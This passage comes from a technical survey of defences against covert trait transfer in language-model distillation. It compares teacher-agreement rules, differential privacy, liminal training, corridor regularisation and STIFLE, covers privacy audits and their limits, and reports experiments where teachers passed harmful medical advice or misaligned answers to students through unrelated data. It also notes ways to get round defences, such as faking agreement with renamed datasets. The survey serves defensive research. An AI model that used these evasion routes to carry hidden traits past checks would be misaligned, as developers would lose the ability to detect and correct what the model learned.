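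Differences in wording caused a similar loss. When one teacher introduced its jokes with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", minimum aggregation produced either label in only 5 of 128 answers. The researchers raised this to 111 with a method that compares the meanings of short continuations and counts similar ones as support for each other. They simplified the comparison by reducing each continuation that began with a label to the label alone. Skills that differ in more than a label would be harder to match.

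An earlier method compares whole replies instead of single tokens, accepting a reply only if it is sufficiently probable under the different models. This was even stricter, and rejected every candidate in a test where each of two teachers began its answers with a different word.

Training the final student can also undo some of the protection. In an experiment with harmful medical advice, the combined teachers gave bad advice in 5 of 320 answers and added a joke to 251. The student gave bad advice in 12 and added a joke to 203. The two evaluations were not fully matched, so this training may not account for the whole difference.

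#### What is proved

The one result Narang and colleagues prove concerns an alternative to their method, in which a developer trains a student while penalising its KL divergence from each of two teachers. They show that the penalty alone leads to an average of the teachers, arithmetic or geometric depending on the direction of the divergence. If one teacher multiplies a token's probability by 1 + d and the other leaves it unchanged, the arithmetic average multiplies it by 1 + d/2, and the geometric average by at least √(1 + d). The penalty therefore weakens a change that only one teacher made but doesn't remove it. Narang and colleagues prove no limit on how much of a trait the final student acquires under either consensus rule.

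### When the teachers share the trait

All of these methods rely on some teachers lacking the trait. Private prediction's guarantee is relative to text from the remaining teachers, so if they have the trait too, the guarantee holds but is useless. Near access-freeness would have no safe model to stay close to if every teacher had the trait. Narang and colleagues assume that more datasets teach the wanted skill than teach any one side effect.

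They tested this with four teachers, all trained to recognise what users want from a voice assistant. One to three of them had also learned to give bad medical advice, and the rest had learned to give harmless advice. The table shows how many of the 80 answers in each case contained bad advice. "Pooled training" means training one model on all the data.

| Teachers trained on bad advice | Pooled training | Minimum | Base-relative | Three of four must agree |
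|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| 2 | 24% | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| 3 | 43% | 16% | 4% | 45% |

Base-relative aggregation worked well even when only one teacher was harmless. Its students recognised users' intentions correctly in 86% to 88% of cases, compared with 66% for the base model. Requiring three teachers to agree had preserved the jokes, but it did not block the bad advice once three teachers gave it. A developer has to choose this threshold without knowing how many teachers share an unwanted trait. Someone could also create false agreement by supplying several datasets under different names.

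If all four teachers had learned to give bad advice, every rule would have treated it as part of the shared skill. This could happen by accident if the task encourages the trait. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't establish that independently collected datasets are different enough. Their harmful teachers all trained on the same data with different random seeds, as did the harmless ones.

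Teachers can also share a trait because they descend from the same base model. Any trait the base model already has will probably appear in every teacher, and base-relative aggregation restores it wherever the teachers disagree. In the animal experiment, the base model named eagles in 19.8% of answers and the final student in 19.6%. The method had removed the trait added by fine-tuning but kept the base model's existing preference.

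Teachers from unrelated base models would be less likely to share traits, but they are harder to combine. Models from different families often divide text into different tokens, and base-relative aggregation has no shared base model to fall back on. The output distributions of less similar teachers also overlap less, which increases the k in near access-freeness.

The method of Flemings and colleagues offers some protection even if all the teachers share a trait, because it keeps every mixture close to the public model. If the public model lacks the trait, this also limits what the teachers can jointly add. But for small per-token limits and without random selection of teachers, their formula allows N teachers a total divergence of about N/4 times the limit for one teacher, or 20 times that limit with 80 teachers.

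### Do small limits per token add up to a useful one?

Vyas and colleagues measured k for two 350-million-parameter language models trained on separate halves of a web text dataset. It averaged 0.228 bits per token, about 7% of the next token's entropy of 3.2 bits. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either original.

This limit is strong against copying. A specific text of 100 tokens might have a probability of about 2⁻³²⁰ under the safe model, and the limit allows the combined model to raise this to about 2⁻³⁰⁰. Each additional token lowers the text's probability by much more than the allowance can raise it. But a trait doesn't become harder to express as the dataset gets longer. Raising its rate from 3% to 30% takes only log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which the allowance reaches after about 15 tokens.

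The same calculation is possible for averaging clipped scores, with teachers in place of prompts. Amin and colleagues measure the cost of each token by ρ, a quantity from concentrated differential privacy that adds up across tokens. Leaving aside their test for tokens that need no sensitive prompt, the cost is

ρ = ½ · (c/(sτ))²,

where c is the clipping range, s the number of predictions averaged and τ the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. They obtained good text with c = 10, s = 250 and τ = 2. To prevent the same rise from 3% to 30%, the total ρ can be at most about 0.6.

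The table applies these limits to number lists of 38 tokens. Its last row uses the earlier figure of 0.006 nats per token for the owl-loving teacher. By Pinsker's inequality, this gives a k of roughly 0.08 bits. The values in the last column are calculated, not measured.

| Rule | Limit per token | Lists before the trait could reach 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped average, 250 teachers | ρ = 0.0002 | 79 |
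| Clipped average, 50 teachers | ρ = 0.005 | 3 |
| Clipped average, 5 teachers | ρ = 0.5 | Less than 1 |
| Smaller probability, two web-text models | 0.228 bits | Less than 1 |
| Smaller probability, two number-list teachers | 0.08 bits | About 1 |

A trusted base model could raise the first figure. If it supplied 80% of the tokens, as in Amin and colleagues' most structured data, 250 teachers could write up to about 400 lists. But the formal limit would cover far fewer lists than the 1,000 at which Dong and colleagues still found little transfer.

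## What do these guarantees cost in usefulness?

Noise strong enough to cover everything from one teacher hides the teacher's skills along with its traits. Even a guarantee for single examples lowers accuracy, takes more computing power, and needs more data in larger batches, though a developer can trade some of these drawbacks against each other. Several defences against covert transfer have much smaller drawbacks because they act on the trait more directly, but they offer no worst-case guarantee.

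### Private training from scratch

Google's VaultGemma gives the clearest picture of the cost in accuracy. It is a language model with one billion parameters (adjustable weights), and its developers used DP-SGD for all of its pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. The VaultGemma Team (2025), in *VaultGemma*, report ε ≤ 2.0 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, with a sequence of 1,024 tokens as the privacy unit. They compare it with Gemma 3, which Google trained without differential privacy, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019:

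| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

The VaultGemma team concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may have causes other than private training, since Google trained VaultGemma on the data it had assembled for the older Gemma 2.

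In return, the team found no memorised text. When they gave the model 50-token openings from about a million training samples, it never reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately. All the non-private Gemma models they tested did so at a detectable rate.

This guarantee would do little to stop a teacher's trait from transferring. Ten thousand number lists of 38 tokens each fill about 370 sequences. If a model shows a trait 3% of the time without the lists, ε = 2 limits the rate to 22% when one sequence carries the trait and to 98% when two do. The team also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate unit, so the guarantee for a whole document can be even weaker.

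### Larger batches, more data and more computing

DP-SGD adds noise once per batch, so a larger batch leaves less noise in the average gradient. VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 sequences on average. For each of the 100,000 updates, 2,048 of Google's TPU chips each processed four sequences at a time, 64 times over. With σ = 0.61, the noise in each coordinate of the average gradient was about a millionth of the clipping norm. In the earlier number-list example, with σ = 1 and batches of 66, it was about 0.015 of the clipping norm, more than 12,000 times as much.

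VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens in total, counting repeats, which is 53,000 for each parameter. The usual recommendation for ordinary training is 20.

The team chose these settings with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error (its loss) from its size and training budget. They adapted the method from *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025), and the predicted loss was within 1% of the actual loss. McKenna and colleagues had trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, at 18 levels of noise. They kept the batch size at 1,024 and calculated afterwards which combinations of ε and batch size would produce each noise level. Their privacy unit was one person, who contributed one sequence of 512 tokens, and δ was 10⁻⁸.

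One study found that the best model size is much smaller for private training than for ordinary training. With a budget of 10²² arithmetic operations, it was about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for ordinary training. For ε between 1 and 10, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters was usually between 1,000 and 100,000. Good settings reduced computation by a factor of 5 to 100 compared with the baselines the researchers tried.

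More computing power can make up for a shortage of data only up to a point. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the gains levelled off at about 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, a loose ε of about 10, and 10²³ operations. Without differential privacy, about two billion examples would be enough for a model 20 times larger.

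These figures are discouraging for anyone who wants a guarantee that covers everything from one teacher. The data budget in the scaling law is the number of contributors, regardless of how many examples each one supplies. A developer with ten teachers would therefore have a data budget of ten, and more text from the same teachers would not increase it.

Larger batches don't make the noise suppress covert traits more than useful skills either. By the earlier formula, aB√T/σ, doubling the batch size B doubles the signal-to-noise ratio of every skill and trait that all the examples share.

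### Private fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from a capable model, so a developer has less to lose. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured how much a model still learns. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, using low-rank adapters and a 512-token sequence as the privacy unit. Of these articles, 355 were about science or AI and were too recent for the model to have seen before. The researchers then asked the model to write articles on the same topics and measured the share of its claims that the real articles supported:

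| Model | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On science topics, private fine-tuning kept a little over a third of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning. On AI topics, it kept about a fifth at ε = 16 and none at ε = 8. The differences between private and ordinary fine-tuning were statistically significant except at ε = 16 on AI topics. Human raters also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles, but both kinds of model retained facts from pretraining about equally well.

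This loss of usefulness may not show up in perplexity, the usual measure of prediction error. On science topics, the private model at ε = 16 often had lower perplexity than the ordinary one, but its articles were less accurate. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the errors to flatter predictions, which leave more probability on wrong alternatives.

They also varied how often a fact appeared in the training data. A private model had to see a fact several times before learning it, and under stricter guarantees it failed to learn even facts that appeared much more often. This is the wrong kind of selectivity for distillation, because a trait can affect all of a teacher's replies, while a piece of knowledge may appear in only a few and so is more likely to be lost.

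Private fine-tuning can look better than ordinary fine-tuning if the comparison model has overfitted. *LLM-CEG* (2026) reports the perplexity of models fine-tuned on clinical text, measured on 50 general sentences with no clinical content. The ordinary model scored 180, while the private ones scored between 120 and 122 at ε = 8, 2 and 0.5. This test measured how well each model had kept its general language ability, not what it had learned about medicine.

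Most evaluations of private fine-tuning test guarantees that protect single records. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to protect everything from one contributor. The first uses group privacy to extend a guarantee for single examples to all of a contributor's examples. The second, user-wise DP-SGD, clips the combined gradient of each contributor's examples during training.

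The first method quickly reduces usefulness as the number of examples per contributor grows, since ε = 8 for a contributor with 100 examples requires ε = 0.08 for each example. The second avoids this loss but needs many contributors, which distillation rarely has.

### A minimum amount of noise

Could better tuning remove most of the cost? Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, prove that any meaningful guarantee requires a certain minimum of noise. They analyse one pass through a shuffled dataset that divides evenly into M batches. The observer sees every noisy update and may know everything else about the data, and the example in question contributes a gradient of the full permitted length. Under these assumptions, at least one of two things must be true:

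- The noise scale σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M).
- The observer can detect the example with an advantage of at least ½(1 − 1/√(4π ln M)), where the advantage is the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms.

In the proof, the example shifts one of the M updates by 1/σ, measured in units of the noise. An observer reports the example as present if the largest of the M values exceeds 1/σ. When the example is present, its own update exceeds 1/σ at least half the time. When it is absent, the values are only noise, and the largest of M standard normal values rarely exceeds √(2 ln M). If 1/σ is greater than √(2 ln M), false alarms are therefore rare and the advantage is close to one half.

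For 50,000 images in batches of 128, M is 390, and the noise scale must be at least 0.29, or the observer has an advantage of at least 44 percentage points. Even for 5.8 billion examples in batches of 256, the minimum noise scale is still 0.17. Poisson sampling has the same noise threshold, but the observer's minimum advantage below it is about 37% smaller, or 28 percentage points for the 50,000 images.

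Reaching the minimum does not make training private. With σ = 0.29 and δ = 2 × 10⁻⁵, ε was at least 19.5 after one pass through the 50,000 images and at least 219 after 25. Ertan and van Dijk still measured large accuracy losses at this noise level. After 25 passes in batches of 128, accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 82.2% to 43.4%. For a 136-million-parameter model that sorts news stories by topic, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 82.6%.

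The size of these losses depends on the set-up. The researchers chose most settings to suit training without noise and then kept them fixed, because they wanted to illustrate the effect of the noise rather than reach the best accuracy. With batches of 512, the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell only from 79.5% to 61.9%. In the backdoor experiment described earlier, Razmi and colleagues trained only the last layers of a network that already recognised images, which kept the loss on the same photographs below three percentage points at ε = 2. VaultGemma's σ of 0.61 is also well above the minimum of about 0.22 for its number of batches.

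Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limitation to the assumed adversary, not to DP-SGD itself. The standard analysis assumes the adversary sees every intermediate update, although a developer may release only the final model. Ertan and van Dijk suggest studying weaker definitions of privacy, such as ones that consider likely datasets instead of all possible ones. For covert traits, such a definition would have to exclude some teachers from consideration, as distribution privacy does.

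### Effects on fairness and robustness

An average loss of accuracy can conceal much larger losses for some groups. Earlier experiments had found that DP-SGD harms some classes and subgroups more than others and makes models easier to fool with altered inputs. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, offer a common explanation, which they prove for a small image network with two classes. Each class has a common and a rare feature that identify it. Leaving clipping aside, the part of their error bound that comes from privacy noise is proportional to

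σₙ / (γ‖u‖),

where σₙ is the noise in each update, γ is a group's share of the data and ‖u‖ is the strength of its identifying feature. Small groups and groups with faint features therefore have the weakest guarantee of accuracy.

The noise also makes the network respond to patterns unrelated to the classes, which an attacker can exploit by altering an input slightly. Robustness to these altered inputs differs from resistance to poisoned training data, which DP-SGD improved in some of the experiments described earlier. Starting from a publicly pretrained model helps less when the public and private data have different features, so Xu and Chen warn against treating pretraining as a complete remedy.

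If the same relationship holds for distillation, how well a signal survives DP-SGD depends on its frequency multiplied by its strength. A trait that faintly marks every list could survive just as well as a skill that strongly marks a few. DP-SGD would be a good defence only against traits whose signals are both rare and faint. This extrapolates from a network far simpler than a language model.

### Liminal training

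*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* proposes a much less demanding defence called liminal training. It adds a penalty for the KL divergence between the base model's next-token probabilities and the student's, measured on the training replies. The penalty stays at full strength during the first of three passes through the data, then declines steadily to zero. This is meant to stop the student from drifting early while leaving it free to learn the task later. The developer needs the base model but doesn't have to know the trait. Each training step requires an extra run of the base model on the same text.

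The researchers tested five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. When the training data were number lists, ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of answering with the teacher's animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points, and liminal training raised it by 0.2. When the data were the teachers' solutions to math problems, the increase was 3.3 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.9 with liminal training. The students' math accuracy rose by 23.0 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 22.2 with liminal training, although one model, Llama 3, lost 7.3 points.

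The timing of the penalty mattered. In another experiment, the teacher solved the problems in French, and the researchers measured how often the student answered English questions in French:

| Penalty | Answers in French | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no fine-tuning | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Liminal training | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
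| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |

French was visible in this training data, so the experiment concerns an unwanted style rather than covert transfer. The trait figures in both experiments are averages over training, because the traits often rose and fell. These averages could understate what a student retains at the end, when the penalty has disappeared. The researchers also tried to study misalignment but could not reliably transfer it through unrelated data, so liminal training remains untested on harmful traits.

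### Corridor regularisation

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* describes a defence that reduced a harmful trait. The developer writes a set of questions with possible answers, some of which express the trait. The base model scores these answers under system prompts that induce the trait and under neutral ones, and the difference gives a single scale for the trait. Every five training steps, the method measures how far the student has moved along this scale. There is no penalty within a fixed distance in either direction, a range called the "corridor". Outside it, the penalty grows with the square of the excess distance.

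In Qwen students of a malicious teacher, the share of misaligned answers fell from 29.55% to 6.45%, with no measurable loss of accuracy on the number task. Owl students named owls 1.7% of the time instead of 30.7%. For all five animals tested, Qwen lost less than 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, while Llama lost about 4. A constant KL penalty against the malicious trait lowered accuracy by about 12 points when it was strong enough to reduce misaligned answers as much as the corridor did.

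To use the corridor, the developer must know the trait well enough to write questions about it. Even then, the measurement can miss part of the trait. The malicious teacher's students ended almost exactly where they started on the scale but still gave misaligned answers 6.45% of the time, compared with 0% for the base model. The paper lists unknown traits and deliberate evasion among the unsolved problems.

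### Finding the trait without knowing it

Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the weights instead. Their method, STIFLE, needs several datasets on different tasks from the same teacher. The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and records how the weights change. The trait is the most consistent part of these changes if it affects every dataset about equally and each skill matters more for some tasks than others.

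Suppose training on three datasets moves the weights 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 units in the trait's direction, and 7, 7 and 1 units in the direction of a skill. The average change is 1 unit for the trait and 5 for the skill, so the average alone would point mostly toward the skill. STIFLE divides each average by the variance across datasets, which is about 0.007 for the trait and 8 for the skill. The results are about 150 and 0.6, so the estimated direction points almost entirely toward the trait. When the directions overlap, STIFLE does the equivalent by multiplying the average change by the inverse of the covariance matrix.

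Egan and colleagues prove that the estimate is close to the trait's direction if the trait is much more consistent than any shared skill and varies independently of the skills, and if the task-specific changes cancel out on average. The theorem also requires at least two more datasets than shared skill directions, so nine datasets allow at most seven such directions, which may be too few for a varied set of tasks.

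The developer learns what the direction means by exaggerating it until the trait appears in the model's answers to unrelated questions. The developer can then write a test for the trait and remove just enough of the direction for the model to pass. The researchers tried this with ten tasks, including number lists, programming and news summaries. They used nine datasets to find the direction and the tenth to test its removal. In each task they evaluated, removing the right amount lowered the animal preference to about the base model's level without harming performance. Removing too much brought the preference back and harmed performance on the task.

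The method always returns a direction, even when there is no trait, so Egan and colleagues describe it as a screening procedure. They tested it only on animal preferences in one Qwen model with rank-8 adapters. A trait that appears only in certain contexts could violate the assumption that all datasets carry it equally.

### Why KL penalties and weight penalties differ

KL penalties reduced transfer in both papers that tested them, while Feng and colleagues found that penalties on the size of the weights could increase it. A weight penalty discourages large changes to the weights, whatever their effect, so it can lead the student to shift slightly toward the teacher's preference instead of memorising the lists. A KL penalty penalises departures from the base model's outputs, and the teacher's trait reaches the student through such departures.

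We can calculate this effect for a simplified version of the penalty. Let p be the teacher's probability for a token, p₀ the base model's, and λ the strength of the penalty. Without the temperature adjustment that liminal training uses, the student's loss is lowest when its probability for the token is

(p + λp₀) / (1 + λ).

If the teacher starts 55% of its lists with an odd number and the base model 50%, the best solution for a student with λ = 1 would be 52.5%. The penalty halves both the trait's signal and what the student learns about the task, which is consistent with the large loss of usefulness under a constant penalty. When λ falls to zero, the best solution is the teacher's 55% again. Liminal training must therefore work because of the path that training takes, and its developers say they have not identified the mechanism.

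The experiments also used different setups. Feng and colleagues saw the large increase in rank-128 students, which had not acquired the trait from 10,000 lists when trained without a penalty. The liminal experiments with number lists used rank-8 students and 7,500 lists, where transfer occurs even without a penalty. For each rank, Feng and colleagues also chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer, while the liminal experiments used one rate throughout. A fair comparison would apply both penalties to students of both ranks and tune the learning rate each time.

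### The methods compared

The table includes agreement between teachers, which Narang and colleagues tested. "Apparently not" means that no published test seems to exist.

| Method | What is guaranteed | Main cost | Tested on covert transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, one example as the unit | A limit on the effect of one example | Accuracy, very large batches, more data | Apparently not |
| DP-SGD with enough noise for a whole dataset | A limit on every trait | The teacher's skills disappear too | Apparently not |
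| Differential privacy with each teacher as the unit | A limit on what one teacher can add | Many teachers with the same skills | Apparently not |
| Agreement between teachers | No limit on the student's trait | Skills that the teachers don't share | Yes, animal preferences |
| Liminal training | Nothing | About 1 point of mathematics accuracy on average, 7 for Llama | Yes, animal preferences |
| Corridor regularisation | Nothing | Up to about 4 points of accuracy; the trait must be known | Yes, animal preferences and malicious answers |
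| STIFLE | A nearly correct direction, if its assumptions hold | Several datasets and fine-tuning runs per teacher | Yes, animal preferences |

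## How tight are the guarantees in practice?

Privacy accounting gives an upper limit on ε, and attacks on the training procedure give a lower one. If an attacker can tell from a trained model whether a certain example was in its data, ε must be large enough to allow that success. The true value lies between the two limits, so the guarantee is tight if they nearly meet. It is loose if the proved ε is much larger than the true one. In that case, a developer trying to limit covert traits could get the same protection with less noise and keep more of the teacher's skills.

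### How an audit works

An audit estimates the lower limit. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, set out the usual procedure, which requires a dataset and one extra example, called a canary:

1. Train many models on the dataset alone and many on the dataset plus the canary, with fresh noise each time.
2. Give every model a score that tends to be higher if it has seen the canary, such as how well it predicts the canary's label.
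3. Guess "canary present" whenever the score is above a threshold chosen beforehand.
4. Count the false alarms and the correct detections.
5. Allow for luck by replacing the false alarm rate with an upper confidence limit, f, and the detection rate with a lower one, d.
6. Calculate the smallest ε that permits these rates.

The last step rearranges the definition of differential privacy, which gives ε ≥ ln((d − δ)/f).

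Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models each way and gets 50 false alarms and 400 correct detections. The observed rates of 5% and 40% give an ε of ln 8, or about 2.1. At 95% confidence, however, the false alarm rate could be as high as 6.5% and the detection rate as low as 36.9%, so the audit shows only that ε is at least about 1.7.

The same rates give a lower limit on μ, the single number used in Gaussian differential privacy. The limit is Φ⁻¹(d) − Φ⁻¹(f), or about 1.18, which converts to an ε of 5.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵. This ε is much higher because it extends the result to attacks with far fewer false alarms than the auditor observed. The conversion assumes that the procedure's privacy follows a Gaussian curve, as DP-SGD's approximately does. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cautions that this assumption can inflate an audit's result.

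The number of models also limits how large an ε an audit can demonstrate. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, calculate that with 500 models trained on each of the two datasets being compared, even an attack that never errs can show only that ε is at least 4.54, at 99% confidence.

### From planted images to single-run audits

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea trained small classifiers on images and shopping records to test whether DP-SGD is more private than its proofs guarantee. Ordinary backdoor images made poor canaries because clipping weakened them. On pictures of clothing, the highest ε the researchers could demonstrate with these images was 0.11, even when training added no noise.

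The researchers therefore designed a canary that lies along the direction in which the training images vary least, so that its gradient stands out even after clipping. They planted up to eight copies and divided the resulting ε by the number of copies. With fixed starting weights, the best attack on the clothing images demonstrated an ε of 0.89 when the proved value was 4, and 1.90 when the proved value was 8.

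Random starting weights made the canary harder to detect. At a proved ε of 4 and a clipping norm of 1, they lowered the demonstrated ε from 0.75 to 0.20. The proofs don't account for this randomness, and a distilled student would have little of it because it starts from a known base model.

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues audited DP-SGD with a more powerful attacker, who sees every noisy update, and used μ to convert the attacker's error rates into a lower bound on ε. The same year, *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* removed the need to train hundreds of models. The auditor prepares thousands of canaries, tosses a coin to decide whether to include each one, and trains a single model. The attacker then guesses which canaries were included and may skip the doubtful ones. If ε = 1 and δ = 0, each guess is right at most 73% of the time, so 90 correct guesses out of 100 would be strong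 evidence against the guarantee. Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri improved the analysis of such guesses in 2024.

In many of these audits, the auditors tried several thresholds, or several numbers of guesses, and reported the highest ε without correcting for the choice. Dorseuil and colleagues simulated this practice on a procedure whose true privacy loss they knew. Audits that claimed 95% confidence overstated the loss up to 19.4% of the time, instead of at most 5%. One remedy is to choose the threshold with some of the scores and use the rest to calculate the limit.

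They then reran one experiment from each of six earlier audits with valid methods. The table shows the average ε that each demonstrated:

| Audit | Attacker's position | Proved ε = 1 | Proved ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Sees the final model, plants examples | 0.20 | 1.1 |
| Nasr and colleagues | Sees every update | 0.04 | 5.4 |
| *One (1) Training Run* | Sees every update, one run | 0.36 | 3.1 |
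| Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri | Sees every update, one run | 0.47 | 4.4 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | Sees the final model, sets the worst starting weights | 0.16 | 8.1 (proved: 10) |
| Cebere, Bellet and Papernot | Sees the final model, plants gradients at every step | 0.49 | 6.6 |

The original method for Nasr and colleagues' experiment gave 0.54 at a proved ε of 1, and the correction reduced that figure by 93%. Some of the drop occurred because the valid methods are cautious. They overstated the privacy loss far less often than the 5% of the time they allow. The low figures in the middle column may therefore be due to too few models as much as to loose proofs.

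### Where theory and attack meet

The proofs are close to tight for an attacker who sees every update. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) presents a single-run audit that demonstrates an ε between 63% and 84% of the proved value for this attacker. Against the same attacker, a better proof could therefore lower the proved ε only modestly.

These proofs may overstate the risk when a developer releases only the final model, and only that model's behaviour matters for a trait. Even so, the last two audits in the table came close to the proved values, but one relied on specially chosen starting weights and the other on gradients that real training examples might never produce.

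Audits that use ordinary starting weights and planted examples still demonstrate an ε far below the proved one. Modi and colleagues trained image classifiers at a proved ε of 10. Audits using the canary of Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea gave lower limits of 2.93 on CIFAR-10 photographs and 3.46 on MNIST digits, while those using a mislabelled image gave 0.47 and 2.45. Weak canaries explain part of such gaps. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that optimised images gave lower limits several times higher than earlier canaries, though the gains were less consistent at small ε.

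Modi and colleagues also changed the training procedure to defeat the audits. Their version of DP-SGD regularly scores the examples, mostly by the size of their gradients, and drops the highest-scoring ones in each class. It discarded up to 10% of the training data. They proved that this filter leaves the guarantee unchanged, because each score depends only on the example itself and on the privately trained model.

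With the filter, the ε demonstrated by the least-variance canary fell to zero on both datasets, while the proved ε was still 10. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Either the filtered procedure is more private than its proof guarantees, or existing attacks miss some of the leakage. The audit cannot show which, because the failure of known attacks does not rule out a better one.

The filter would probably do little against a covert trait. It removes unusual examples, and a signal that every list carries doesn't make any of them unusual.

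### Audits of language models

Auditors of language models use pieces of text as canaries. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes replacing some examples in a collection of emails with canaries, then fine-tuning on the collection with and without differential privacy. Google's Gemma 3 generates 30-token endings for some of the canaries. The auditors keep only endings that are moderately hard to predict, because these worked well in earlier experiments.

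*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses canaries based on personal records. For each one, the model has to complete a text that stops just before an email address or phone number. The auditors planted 800 canaries at six frequencies and kept another 1,000 out of training for comparison. Repeating a canary makes it easier to detect, but the result then concerns several examples, so the auditor has to compare it with the weaker guarantee for a group.

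These audits look for memory of particular strings, so a student that had acquired a trait without memorising any list would pass.

### Errors in the software

Sometimes an audit shows that ε is higher than the bound the developer proved. Unless the result is a chance error, either the software or the proof is wrong. One test case in *Let's Ask Gauss* was a faulty version of DP-SGD that scaled its noise to half the clipping norm it actually used. The paper's audit detects violations that earlier audits missed.

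Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, checked the code more directly. Their tool runs a program on two neighbouring datasets and forces every noise-adding step to return the same result both times. Any later difference in steps that should not depend on the data reveals a leak. The tool also measures how far apart the inputs to each noisy step are and compares this with the maximum that the program declares. In 12 open-source libraries, the researchers found 13 violations, including these:

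- SmartNoise SDK limited extreme values in the data but then calculated a covariance from the original values.
- Synthcity added no noise at all under one choice of settings.
- MOSTLY AI's engine could spend its privacy budget twice on the same column and report it once.
- Opacus, a library for DP-SGD, calculated its expected batch size from the exact number of training examples, which is itself private if neighbouring datasets differ in size.

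*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains how the problem in Opacus can reveal whether an example was in the dataset. DP-SGD divides the noisy sum of gradients by the expected batch size. If that size changes when one example leaves the dataset, the scale of the noise changes too. A model with 20,000 weights provides 20,000 samples of the noise at each step, enough to estimate its scale to within about 0.5%. Increasing the expected batch size from four to five reduces the scale by 20%.

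Wang and colleagues audited four published methods on datasets of this size, and all four had greater privacy loss than claimed. An earlier audit of Opacus on a small dataset showed an ε of about 2.5, while the software reported 1.2. This gap shrinks as the dataset grows, but Wang and colleagues calculate that it can still be noticeable with 60,000 images.

Dividing by a constant chosen without looking at the data avoids the problem. The error would also not help anyone tell a student from its matched control, because both train on the same number of examples. But errors in clipping or in the amount of noise would weaken a limit on traits, just as they weaken a limit on single examples.

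### Bounds for a single threat

Differential privacy limits every possible attack on an example. A developer worried about only one kind of attack can sometimes prove a stronger limit from the same noise. *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference Attacks* (Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues, 2024) proves such limits for two kinds of attack. In membership inference, the attacker tries to work out which of several candidate records was in the training data. In attribute inference, the attacker already knows most of a record and tries to infer the rest, such as a person's race or age.

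The guarantees limit the attacker's advantage over guessing from prior knowledge, scaled so that an attacker who is always right has an advantage of 1. The proof needs to consider only the two values of the secret that are easiest to tell apart, each equally likely. The largest possible advantage in that case equals the total variation distance between the distributions of training results for the two values.

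The limit on attribute inference can be much lower than the general limit because the two possible records are mostly identical, so their gradients may be close together. The general guarantee has to cover gradients of maximum length that point in opposite directions. Suppose that guarantee is μ = 1 for replacing a record, which limits the advantage to 38 percentage points. If the gradients of the two versions are never more than a tenth of the maximum distance apart, then with heavy noise μ is about 0.1 and the limit is 4 points.

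Cherubin and colleagues approximate the distribution of the noisy gradients with a single Gaussian, and the approximation improves as more noise is added. Their limits on membership inference match those of existing numerical methods and are much faster to compute. Their limit on attribute inference depends on the actual data. Both types of limit assume that the attacker sees every intermediate model. The researchers report that they tried and failed to find tighter limits for an attacker who sees only the final model.

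A similar calculation is possible for covert traits if the secret is which of two teachers wrote the lists. In the earlier example with batches of 66, the limit for a whole teacher required a noise scale σ of 2,060, because replacing the teacher's replies could reverse every gradient in a batch. Suppose instead that the two teachers' replies to a prompt produce unrelated gradients of length C, and that the differences between these gradients are unrelated across prompts. The sums for a batch would then differ by about √(2 × 66) · C, or 11.5C, instead of the worst case of 132C.

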